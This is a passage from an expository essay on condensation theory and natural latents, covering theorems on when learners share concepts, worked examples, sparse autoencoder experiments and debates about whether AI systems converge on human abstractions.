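Ann and Ben share a house, and Cleo lives across the street. Each evening all three write down whether it rained and whether they had a headache. Ann and Ben also write down whether their house had a power cut. If the rain, the power cut and the three headaches are independent, each with a chance of one half, then Ann's and Ben's diaries each record 3 bits per evening and Cleo's records 2. All three diaries share the bit about rain, and only Ann's and Ben's share the bit about the power cut.

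A good condensation has one latent for rain, one for the power cut, and one for each person's headache. The rain latent contributes to all three diaries, and the power-cut latent contributes to Ann's and Ben's. The table compares this condensation with three poor ones. The first copies each diary into its own notebook, and the second puts all five bits in a single notebook. The third is the same as the good one except that it puts the power cut in the same notebook as the rain.

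| Query | Fewest possible bits | Good condensation | Separate copies | Single notebook | Power cut with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Cleo | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ann and Ben | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ann and Cleo | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben and Cleo | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Only the good condensation is perfect. The last one requires too much reading for just one query, the one about Cleo alone, because the clerk has to read about a power cut that Cleo's diary doesn't mention. Under a compression measure based only on the bottom row, three of the four condensations would be equally good.

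### When a perfect condensation exists

The excess of a score over its minimum is the sum of two amounts, neither of which can be negative:

- the uncertainty that remains about the latents in the sum for someone who already knows the variables in the query;
- any dependence among those latents that the latents above them don't explain.

A condensation is perfect exactly when both amounts are zero for every query. Theorem 5.10 in Eisenstat's paper states this as two conditions, which Gillen and Chiang (2026) restate in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*. First, each given variable must by itself determine every latent that contributes to it. Second, the latents must form a Bayesian network with an arrow from Y_A to Y_B whenever A strictly contains B, so that, given the latents above it, only the latents below a latent can give further information about it. The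 first condition is redundancy again, and the second extends mediation to many latents.

Many simple systems have no perfect condensation. Take a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, where the lamp is on when the two switches are in different positions. If the switches are set independently and each is equally likely to be up or down, any two of the three variables (the two switches and the lamp) are independent. A latent that contributed to two of them would have to be a function of each, and only a constant can be a function of two independent variables. So each variable needs its own one-bit notebook, and a query about all three requires reading 3 bits, although any two determine the third. Demski notes that in such cases even an approximately perfect condensation can be impossible.

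Data that fall into clusters come much closer. Gillen and Chiang work through 36 points in a plane, which form four clusters in two groups, and compare three models:

- A model that generates the points one at a time, each from all the earlier ones, has a perfect score for the first point. Its score for the last point is terrible, because everything before it contributes to it.
- A model that turns one vector of random noise into all 36 points has a good score only for the query about all of them.
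- A model with latents for the centres of the clusters, the centres of the groups and the clusters' common shape does well on most queries.

The third model isn't perfect either, since a single point doesn't reveal its cluster's centre exactly.

### What two perfect condensations have in common

Suppose two learners have perfect condensations of the same given variables. By Theorem 5.15, for any set A, the first learner's Y_A *together with all the latents above it* is a function of the corresponding group in the second learner's condensation, and vice versa.

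The diaries show why the theorem has to compare groups of latents. Suppose a second learner's notebook for Ann and Ben records whether exactly one of the two events, rain and a power cut, took place. This takes 1 bit, the same as recording the power cut, and all the scores stay perfect. But the new notebook gives no information about the power cut unless it is read together with the notebook about rain. The latent for rain has no latents above it, so the two learners' versions must match by themselves. Neither learner can mix the power cut into the rain latent, because Cleo's diary would then no longer determine that latent.

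For the rotating gear, this implies that efficient learners all separate speed from temperature, which the natural latent theorem could not show and which subclaim 1b, that abstractions are roughly discrete, would lead one to expect. Suppose two films each show the speed exactly, two thermometer readings each show the temperature exactly, and speed and temperature are independent. A latent that contributed to both kinds of observation would have to be a function of speed alone and also of temperature alone, so it would be constant. The latent for the films therefore has to be a recoding of the speed, and the latent for the thermometers a recoding of the temperature. A learner that used speed + temperature and speed − temperature would have to tag both with all four observations, so it would have to retrieve the temperature as well to answer a query about one film.

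As with natural latents, the observations would not separate speed and temperature if each one revealed both. The result also requires speed and temperature to be independent. If friction heats the gear, they are correlated but may have no exact common part, in which case no condensation of the four observations is perfect.

### Scores near the minimum

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem (Theorem 6.8) covers imperfect condensations. It bounds the uncertainty about one learner's latents for someone who knows a chosen group of the other learner's latents. The argument goes like this, with Y as the latent of the first learner that we want to recover:

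1. Choose several sets of given variables, each of which nearly determines Y.
2. The second learner's latents that contribute to any one of these sets determine the variables in it, so they nearly determine Y too.
3. Take two of the sets, and the two collections of latents that go with them. If the collections share no information beyond the latents they have in common, those common latents must nearly determine Y. This is the inequality behind the approximate natural latent theorem, so the errors add up.
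4. Bring in further sets in the same way until only the latents of interest are left.

In the diary example, Y could be the weather. The second learner has up to four latents that contribute to Ann's diary, but only the latent for all three diaries also contributes to both Ben's and Cleo's.

Now suppose that each diarist gets the weather wrong on 1% of days. The first learner's top latent is the true weather. The second learner's is whatever Ann wrote, with notes in Ben's and Cleo's notebooks on the days when they disagree with her. One diary leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the true weather, and the second learner's latents add no error in step 3. The theorem therefore guarantees that the second learner's top latent leaves at most 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 bits of uncertainty, and it actually leaves 0.08. The learners have slightly different concepts of the day's weather, and the theorem limits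 how different they can be.

With worse scores, information about one latent can leak into its neighbours. The theorem then allows a somewhat larger group of the second learner's latents than those at or above A, to capture the leaked information. A larger group improves the bound but weakens the conclusion, since a group containing every latent would determine everything.

To get conclusions that are easier to interpret, Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, defines an *almost perfect condensation*. It has few latents, any two branches of its hierarchy are nearly independent given the latents they share, and any set of more than some number r of the given variables to which a latent contributes nearly determines that latent. This last condition is more lenient than the one for perfect condensations, because no single variable has to reveal the latent.

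That allows for the bias of a coin or die, which no single toss reveals. In Eisenstat's example, a bag holds biased dice, and each observation is the sum of one roll each from two different dice. If each die contributes to enough observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, the biases form an almost perfect condensation.

How closely the latents match depends on a further property. A condensation is *well-separated* if, of any two latents, at least one contributes to more than r variables to which the other does not. Eisenstat sketches three results without giving full proofs:

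- If both condensations are almost perfect and well-separated, their latents match one to one.
- If only one of them is well-separated, the other's latents fall into groups that match its latents one to one.
- If neither is, a small set of latents in each condensation nearly determines any single latent in the other.

A random walk illustrates the weakest of these. Suppose a walker steps left or right at random each second, and the given variables are the walker's positions. One learner splits the timeline roughly in half, stores the position at the cut, and repeats this on each half down to single seconds. Another learner does the same with slightly different cuts. Both hierarchies have exactly the required independence, because the future of a walk depends on its past only through the present position. But their latents don't match one to one, because they are positions at different moments.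 If one learner stores the position after 50 steps, which has an entropy of 3.9 bits, and the other stores the positions after 48 and 52 steps, then about 1 bit of uncertainty about the first learner's latent remains even when both of the other's are known.

### Natural latents as a special case

Gillen and Chiang show how to convert each kind of latent into the other. To turn a natural latent into a condensation, they place it at the top, where it contributes to all the observables, and give each observable its own latent containing a full copy of that observable. The copies add little to the score, which counts only the information not already in the natural latent. If the natural latent is approximate, the resulting condensation has at most about twice its error. The agreement theorem for natural latents is then the case of Theorem 5.15 in which all the shared information is at the top,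 where the latent has to match on its own because no others lie above it.

One condensation can contain several natural latents. Rain and the power cut together are a natural latent over Ann's and Ben's diaries, and rain alone is one over Ben's and Cleo's. The three diaries together have no natural latent. Such a latent would have to be a function of Cleo's diary, which leaves out the power cut, so it couldn't account for everything that Ann's and Ben's diaries share.

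Given a good condensation, a *weak* natural latent always exists. It consists of every latent that contributes to more than one observable, here rain and the power cut. The diaries are independent given these two latents, and any two of the three diaries are enough to recover both. In general, a weak natural latent must be recoverable when any one observable is missing, whereas an ordinary one must be recoverable from each observable alone. Gillen and Chiang prove that a group of observables has an ordinary natural latent if there is approximately no further structure within the group, so that everything its members share is common to all of them.

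The theories also share a weakness. The objectivity theorem compares two condensations of the same given variables with the same joint distribution, so it does not cover agents whose beliefs about those variables differ. In the earlier example of the million-bit line, Alice's empty latent and Bob's copy of the message each give a nearly perfect condensation under that agent's beliefs, but the latents have almost nothing in common.

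### Efficiency in place of a model class

Like the natural latent theorem, condensation does not restrict the form of the function from latents to given variables. It requires the latents to be efficient to consult, instead of assuming a shared model class. In the talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) presents the uniqueness theorem as a step towards explaining why networks' representations correspond, to some degree, to each other and to human concepts.

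Efficiency is a substantial assumption, though. The staircase lamp shows that it can be impossible even in a very simple world, and the theorem gives no reason to think that brains or trained networks organise their information this way. A network that has minimised its prediction loss could store all its information in the equivalent of a single notebook.

The learners must also start with the same given variables. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, explains that the agents must agree that these variables exist, for example that a certain instrument has a reading, but needn't agree on every question about them. The variables need not be directly observable, and Demski's review suggests thinking of them as questions that interest the agents. That makes the assumption harder to satisfy, because learners with different interests would then condense different variables, and the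 theorem would not compare them. The assumption is similar to requiring next-token predictors to share a vocabulary, but stricter, because the division into variables determines which latents exist.

As with natural latents, any one-to-one recoding of a latent counts as the same latent. But condensation limits mixing more than linear identifiability does, because a latent can mix in information only from the latents above it. Two perfect condensations must therefore agree on the top latent and on which given variables each further piece of information belongs to.

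### Scoring features of language models

Eisenstat's paper gives no method for finding a good condensation. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, scored features from existing methods on short passages of text and compared the results. The given variables were the tokens of each passage. Kirchner recorded a network's activations at the last token of each of 50,000 passages, then extracted features from these activations with a sparse autoencoder, with principal components and, as a control, with random directions. Each feature became a latent that was either on or off and contributed to the token positions it was correlated with. The score was the number of bits saved compared with storing every token separately.

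| Data | Shared concepts | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences of eight tokens | seven yes-or-no concepts, each true 15% of the time | sparse autoencoder, with 86% of the possible saving |
| Openings of children's stories | phrases such as "once upon a time" | sparse autoencoder |
| Five random words, then the first one repeated | which of 50 words came first | principal components |
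| Random passages from the web | none tied to a position | no method saved more than about 0.1 bits |

In the third row, the shared concept is a choice among 50 words, which takes 5.6 bits to specify. Each sparse autoencoder feature stood for a single word and was inactive on about 98% of passages, while each principal component divided the words into two coarse sets. With only four features, the coarse divisions conveyed more information. Kirchner interprets the result as showing whether a method's assumptions suit the shape of the concepts, and suggests that a sparse autoencoder that breaks one concept into fifty features will produce many latents with the same contribution set.

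The last row shows how much the results depend on the choice of given variables. Web text surely contains shared concepts, but they don't occur at fixed positions in a random passage. Kirchner thinks that phrases or clauses might work better as given variables than token positions.

Kirchner says that none of this tests the objectivity theorem. The proposed test is to train two sparse autoencoders from different random seeds and check whether their groups of latents determine each other. Separate autoencoder runs on GPT-2 find different unstable features that occupy much the same space. Under condensation, this could count as agreement if the features contribute to the same tokens, so the runs might pass the test even though their individual features don't match.

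### Objections and missing extensions

Demski doubts that condensation is a good model of thinking. It counts the work of fetching information but not the work of computing with it, so a notebook that took a century to decipher would score as well as a clear one. The retrieval rule is also artificial. If the clerk could follow an index instead of fetching every notebook with a matching tag, the arrangement that took the least retrieval work would be to write out a separate answer to each question and each combination of questions, and shared concepts would have no use. Demski suggests that counting storage as well as retrieval might make them useful again, since separate answers take up a lot of space.

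A reader of the review found a smaller defect in the paper's definition of equivalence, which requires two sets of variables to be the same size. A given variable that never changes adds no information, but including it produces a set that is no longer equivalent to the original.

The theory also has a difficulty when the latents are strings of data and the score is their length. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of a random string of bits in which 70% are ones. Ideally, a top latent would record the 70% and each bit would have its own short latent. But no string can be shorter than one bit, so knowing the proportion doesn't shorten the latent for any single bit. Grouping the bits into blocks does reduce the length, but it gives bad scores for queries about one or two bits. Demski proposes symbols whose lengths may be fractions of a bit, but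 leaves the details open.

Eisenstat lists several things the theory still lacks:

- *Natural examples.* The dice are artificial, and the theory needs interesting data to which its theorems apply.
- *A better measure of evidence.* Counting variables is crude. If a latent describes the shape of a region, the colours of many neighbouring points reveal less about it than the same number of scattered points. The condition could require instead that the observed points lie close to every part of the region.
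- *Latents of similar size.* The condition on separation suits a tree and a leaf, whose latents contribute to very different numbers of points in a picture. For a tree and one of its large branches it creates a conflict. One can't work out the tree's overall shape without looking at the branch, but the theorem needs to recover the tree's latent without it.
- *Systems with structure at every scale.* Near its critical temperature, a magnet consists of large regions of aligned atoms that contain smaller regions of the same form. Physicists describe it with averages at successively coarser scales, and the objectivity theorem might say how two such descriptions are related.
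- *A link to compression.* The definition of an almost perfect condensation has no clear connection to the score.

The excess score splits into uncertainty about the latents and unexplained dependence among them, so a condensation with low excess on every query satisfies the conditions on recovery and independence, though it may still have many latents. The converse is harder. In an almost perfect condensation, a die's bias may be recoverable only from many observations, so the score for a query about one observation can be well above the minimum.

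## How supporters and critics of natural abstractions read these results

Wentworth and other writers on natural abstractions have argued for years about when learners agree. They have used the theorems about classifiers, causal learners and sparse dictionaries less than one might expect, but many of their disputes are about the conditions in those theorems.

### The evidence behind the natural latent theorem

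Wentworth and Lorell open their 2025 paper on natural latents with a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal structures. In identifiability terms, such theories are in the same equivalence class. But the paper cites no work on nonlinear ICA or causal representation learning, where researchers have studied this problem closely. Its five references are an article by Quine from 1975, a paper on sparse autoencoders, a blog post on merging language models, the paper by Huh and colleagues, and Judea Pearl's textbook on causality.

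Wentworth and Lorell don't infer from Quine's problem that minds will disagree. They think concepts mostly do converge, and they give these examples:

- Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word.
- Neural networks seem to contain representations of human concepts, which sparse autoencoders can extract.
- Engineers can merge different networks, and Huh and colleagues found similar representations in separately trained ones.

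The examples of agreement are real, but they don't show that the world causes it. Babies have similar brains, and Chan, Lang and Jenner note that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about minds in general. Engineers usually merge models that were fine-tuned from the same original, so the models start with a common representation. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can find different features, and researchers dispute how closely vision and language models match.

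Wentworth doesn't want anyone to apply the theory directly to language models yet. When a reader asked how the 2025 paper might help with AI safety, Wentworth replied that people who try to apply it this way are "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and intelligence. Wentworth plans to finish the underlying theory of agency first. This view is consistent with citing networks as evidence of convergence, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since language models are among the few minds whose insides researchers can examine in detail. Interpretability remains a long-term aim, and *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the valuable version of it as matching things inside a network with the things in the environment they represent.

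Chan, Lang and Jenner come a little closer to the identifiability literature, pointing out that research on disentangled representations shares tools and motivations with Wentworth's programme. They add that representation learning researchers mostly want useful representations and don't claim that all learners share them.

### Two particles and the choice of variables

Several objections in their 2023 critique are identifiability problems under other names. One is that every definition of a natural abstraction depends on how someone divides the world into variables.

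Their counterexample has two particles on a line, known to be either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a system by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles. In that description, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

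Suppose the particles are both near +10 or both near −10, with equal chances, and each has its own Gaussian scatter with a standard deviation of 1. With the two positions as observables, the side the particles are on is an almost perfect natural latent. The sum and the difference of two independent Gaussians with equal variance are independent, so the difference between the positions is independent of the centre of mass. If those two quantities are the observables instead, their only natural latent is a constant. Apart from a change of scale, this change of variables is the same 45-degree rotation that made two Gaussian factors unidentifiable, but here it acts on the observables.

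Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe gives "a very strong preferred way" to slice it up. Using variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space makes no sense, he argued, because nothing in an agent's experience mixes them that way. One can still describe each patch in many ways, but the choice of description doesn't change what information the patches share.

One critic was not convinced, because the centre of mass and the distances from it are a very reasonable description of a large number of particles but aren't local. Many small local changes of variables can also overlap and add up to a change that involves every variable.

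Assuming locality removes an ambiguity about the observables, much as assuming a model class removes one about the latents. Locality is a plausible assumption about physics, but learners often don't observe separate places separately. A microphone in a crowded room records a sum of voices from all over the room, and separating them is a textbook use of ICA. A learner that receives only such sums must recover the local variables before it can use them, and whether it can is an identifiability question.

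### Infinite limits and hidden encodings

Wentworth's early results were about limits. The *telephone theorem* is about a chain of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The information that later variables carry about the first can't increase or fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Wentworth concluded that in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

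Chan, Lang and Jenner object that most useful concepts don't survive in the limit of infinite distance. A gear's rotational speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has erased that information by the time it reaches another galaxy. They ask whether intermediate distances have separate levels of abstraction or a smooth transition. Identifiability theorems have a similar gap between the unlimited data they assume and real training sets.

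Wentworth agreed with the objection and later admitted that the finite case was harder than expected. Wentworth and Lorell then developed natural latents, which they presented as handling approximation well, "a major piece missing previously". This improved the theorem by adding error bounds for mediation and redundancy, but the theorem still has no general bound for two agents whose predictions differ slightly.

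Some readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that this last gap is a defect. They suggested that perhaps a small update should sometimes change the latents, since a short paper that reports a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up a whole subject even though it contains few bits. Others argued that two networks with similar training data are probably much closer than the agents in the counterexample, and that the KL divergence is a poor measure of closeness. One suggestion was a measure that accounts for interventions. Nielsen and colleagues similarly replaced the KL divergence for classifiers with distances under which close models do have similar representations. In both cases, someone still has to show that trained learners are close by the new measure.

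The 2023 critique also points out that information theory ignores how information is encoded. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, yet someone who has only the output can't use that information. When people say two minds share an abstraction, they usually mean it is fairly easy to translate between one mind's version and the other's. Wentworth also agreed with this point, and had been working mainly on encoding for the previous month.

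Linear identifiability does better on this point because a simple readout can translate between representations that differ by a linear map. The natural latent theorem doesn't guarantee such a simple translation, but it covers many more pairs of agents.

### When do good summaries exist?

Another alignment researcher, who had separately hoped to develop a theory like Wentworth's, reviewed it at about the same time. The review explains the hope behind the theory with a box of gas that has numbered particles. Suppose we want to predict the velocity of particle 57 after a long time. Once we know the average energy, we can give a standard probability distribution for the velocity. A somewhat more intelligent predictor can't do better, because that would take a nearly perfect simulation of the whole box. So even a superintelligence would need the concept of energy, or something equivalent. The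 hope is that concepts like "tree" and "window" are a little like energy in this way.

The reviewer thought this an appealing goal but found that the mathematics did not achieve it. One of Wentworth's theorems applies only to infinitely many variables, whereas real systems have finitely many.

Another result was a generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. It applies to systems with sparse connections and some hidden parameters. Roughly, if a short summary of the data contains all the information the data provide about those parameters, then most of the variables follow a distribution from the *exponential family*, a class that includes the Gaussian. The reviewer objected that the theorem assumes such a summary exists, when the interesting question is why one so often does. Wentworth accepted that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems".

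Identifiability theorems can have the same gap. For example, Reizinger and colleagues' recovery theorem assumes that the world has the form of a classifier but doesn't explain why it would.

The reviewer expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would determine which of them it used. Adragna illustrates this worry with a collection of dogs. Each group of dogs has its own natural latent, which contains whatever its members have in common, such as being dogs with three legs and grey fur. Ten dogs form more than a thousand groups of two or more, and the definition doesn't specify which of these latents an AI system would learn.

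### Sharks, dolphins and convergent abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* builds this dependence on the learner into its position, arguing that learners arrive at the same abstractions when they have similar environments and selection pressures, and that the agreement may break when those change. The post compares this to evolution, where sharks and dolphins came to have similar bodies despite very different ancestors, because both need to move fast through water. Squid hunt in the same water but look quite different, because they have no spine.

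According to the post, some abstractions should be very widespread, because computation always takes resources and so every learner benefits from compression. An apple has around 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few variables such as position and momentum are enough for most purposes. Aliens would probably have arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. They would be more likely to share our concepts of "container" or "tool" if they lived at our scale, and "chair" or "promise" if they learned from human data.

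The convergent abstraction hypothesis is weaker than Wentworth's. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, the low-dimensional summaries of a system that matter far away from it are exactly the concepts people typically use, and a wide variety of minds will learn them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that learners often converge but attributes this to learning under shared pressures, so agreement between similar systems doesn't prove that an abstraction is a feature of the world. The post counts natural latents as one important source of convergence among others.

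Its main example is a study of image classifiers by Fort and colleagues. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make them label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues gave their networks each picture at several resolutions and required consistent answers. The attacks that still succeeded made changes that people understand. One attack, for instance, turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark contour and using the white of the cloud as snow.

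So human-like concepts of mountains and elephants seem to depend partly on the architecture, even when the training pictures all come from the internet. The ordinary classifiers had matched people only on the kind of data used to train them, and identifiability theorems also apply only to that kind of data. The post is less precise than the theorems because it doesn't specify which conditions are enough for which concepts, but it covers real networks, which the theorems often don't.

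The difference matters for AI safety. People should be able to rely on a model's concept of goodness if it is natural in the strong sense. But if it agrees with ours only within a narrow range of conditions, strong optimisation could find cases where the two differ.

One reader replied that nearly all learners are under pressure to predict well and use resources efficiently, and that a hypothesis that needs more shared pressures than these is too weak to be interesting. Another suggested training one learner on another's outputs to see whether the two generalise alike. This would be a good test of behaviour, but in Nielsen and colleagues' distillation experiments, students that matched their teachers' accuracy could still lose much of what the teachers represented.

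### Clusters and warped pictures

In the same discussion, a reader came very close to identifiability theory without using the term, pointing out that colours can form a tight cluster in RGB coordinates but not in coordinates based on hue. If concepts are clusters, then natural concepts require a natural choice of coordinates.

Another reader replied that concepts don't have to be clusters. This reader sampled points from a mixture of two Gaussians, then applied a smooth, invertible warp that made the clusters vanish. The shortest rule for describing the points still involved two modes, and one could still guess fairly well which mode each point came from.

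The word "shortest" is essential here. Suppose two learners model dots on a line, each assuming an equal mixture of two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, followed by a warp. One learner puts the centres 6 apart and the other puts them 1 apart. With suitable warps, both reproduce the same smooth distribution of dots exactly. For a dot at the 75th percentile, the first learner is almost certain that it came from the right-hand Gaussian, while the second gives this a probability of 68%. More dots would not resolve the disagreement. The learners will agree on the concept only if they agree about which warp is simpler.

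### Data that people made

A critic with a background in theoretical physics accepts that networks are converging but doubts that they are converging on reality. Vision models learn from photographs people chose to take, and language models from text people chose to write. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people still design the instruments and decide what to measure. A network trained only on simulations of galaxies or quantum systems might develop concepts with no human counterpart.

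The critic also attacks Wentworth's favourite example, that a few quantities summarise a gas for any observer, whatever its mind is like. The critic objects that physicists must divide a continuous range of states into cells to define the entropy of a gas, and nothing in the physics fixes the size of the cells. This seems to me the weaker argument.

For a fixed number of particles, changing the cell size only adds a constant to the entropy and doesn't affect the energy or the volume. The point about data is harder to answer. If people's choices explain why the networks agree, a change in training data could end the agreement.

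### From "identifiable in this class" to "any learner will find it"

An identifiability theorem covers the latents in a particular class of models. To conclude from it that any capable learner will find those latents, one must also assume that capable learners end up in that class, with suitable data and a close enough fit.

Chan, Lang and Jenner say the premise could come from a *selection theorem*, which shows that a system under a certain pressure, such as natural selection or a training method, will develop a certain property. In 2023 they knew of no selection theorem that implied any form of the Universality Hypothesis, and they warned readers not to treat the existing theorems as significant evidence for most of its claims. Wentworth basically agreed. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem about stochastic gradient descent is a step toward one, but it covers only linear networks and doesn't prove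 that training reaches the solution it describes.

The premise about data can fail even when learners share a model class, as it did for the two learners in the greenhouse. Li and colleagues calculate only what a learner can identify from a *given* set of possible interventions.

The natural latents theorem's assumption about the model class is easier to satisfy, because Bob's model can have almost any form. But someone still has to show that real learners meet the theorem's other assumptions.

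*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that, even when all of this holds, identifiability results recover an equivalence class and not "a unique latent state of the world". On this view, which philosophers call structuralism, scientific knowledge concerns relations and invariants, and the latents are only convenient coordinates for them. A representation is good enough if it supports every distinction an analyst can produce by changing the conditions.

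This fits the linear theorems, since a learner that describes a gear by its speed and temperature has recovered the same structure as one that uses their sum and difference. A defender of subclaim 1b, that abstractions are roughly discrete, can't accept that equivalence and so has to defend the stronger assumptions behind ICA or perfect condensations.

### From "not identifiable in general" to "learners will diverge"

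A negative theorem does not imply that learners will disagree. The theorems of Hyvärinen and Pajunen and of Locatello and colleagues show only that other solutions fit the data equally well. Predicting that learners will disagree also requires assuming that they choose different solutions.

*Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (2026) includes such an assumption. It reads the disentanglement result as an instance of a general problem, that observations don't determine a model of the world. But its reasoners also draw inferences differently. Some rely more on signals they can show to others, such as a written log, and some rely more on rich internal states that are hard to communicate. Their conclusions diverge because of the general problem and this difference together.

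Learners with the same preferences can agree about something the data don't determine. In the example of the computer that simulates a coin, the tosses reveal only the ratio of the hidden mean to the standard deviation. Suppose two learners both set the standard deviation to 1 by habit. If heads comes up 69% of the time, both will report a mean of 0.5. Both will be wrong if the computer used a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, or a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 6.

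Real networks may share tendencies of this kind. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists the usual candidates, which Huh and colleagues proposed: a bias towards simple solutions, larger capacity, and the need to perform many tasks at once. It concludes that most results show some convergence, some of the time, between models trained for similar tasks.

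Of these pressures, simplicity is the best candidate for making learners agree, because it can favour one solution among many that fit equally well. However, Buchholz and Schölkopf's autoencoder suggests that it can favour a wrong one. Larger networks can represent more solutions, so capacity by itself could just as well increase disagreement, and adding tasks doesn't remove the linear ambiguity.

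Researchers therefore have to measure case by case how often learners diverge in practice. A pessimist would expect the large effect of the random seed in Locatello and colleagues' experiments. In Shi and colleagues' small classifiers, however, most of the disagreement came from networks that had learned different functions, and no theorem about equally good solutions could have predicted that disagreement.
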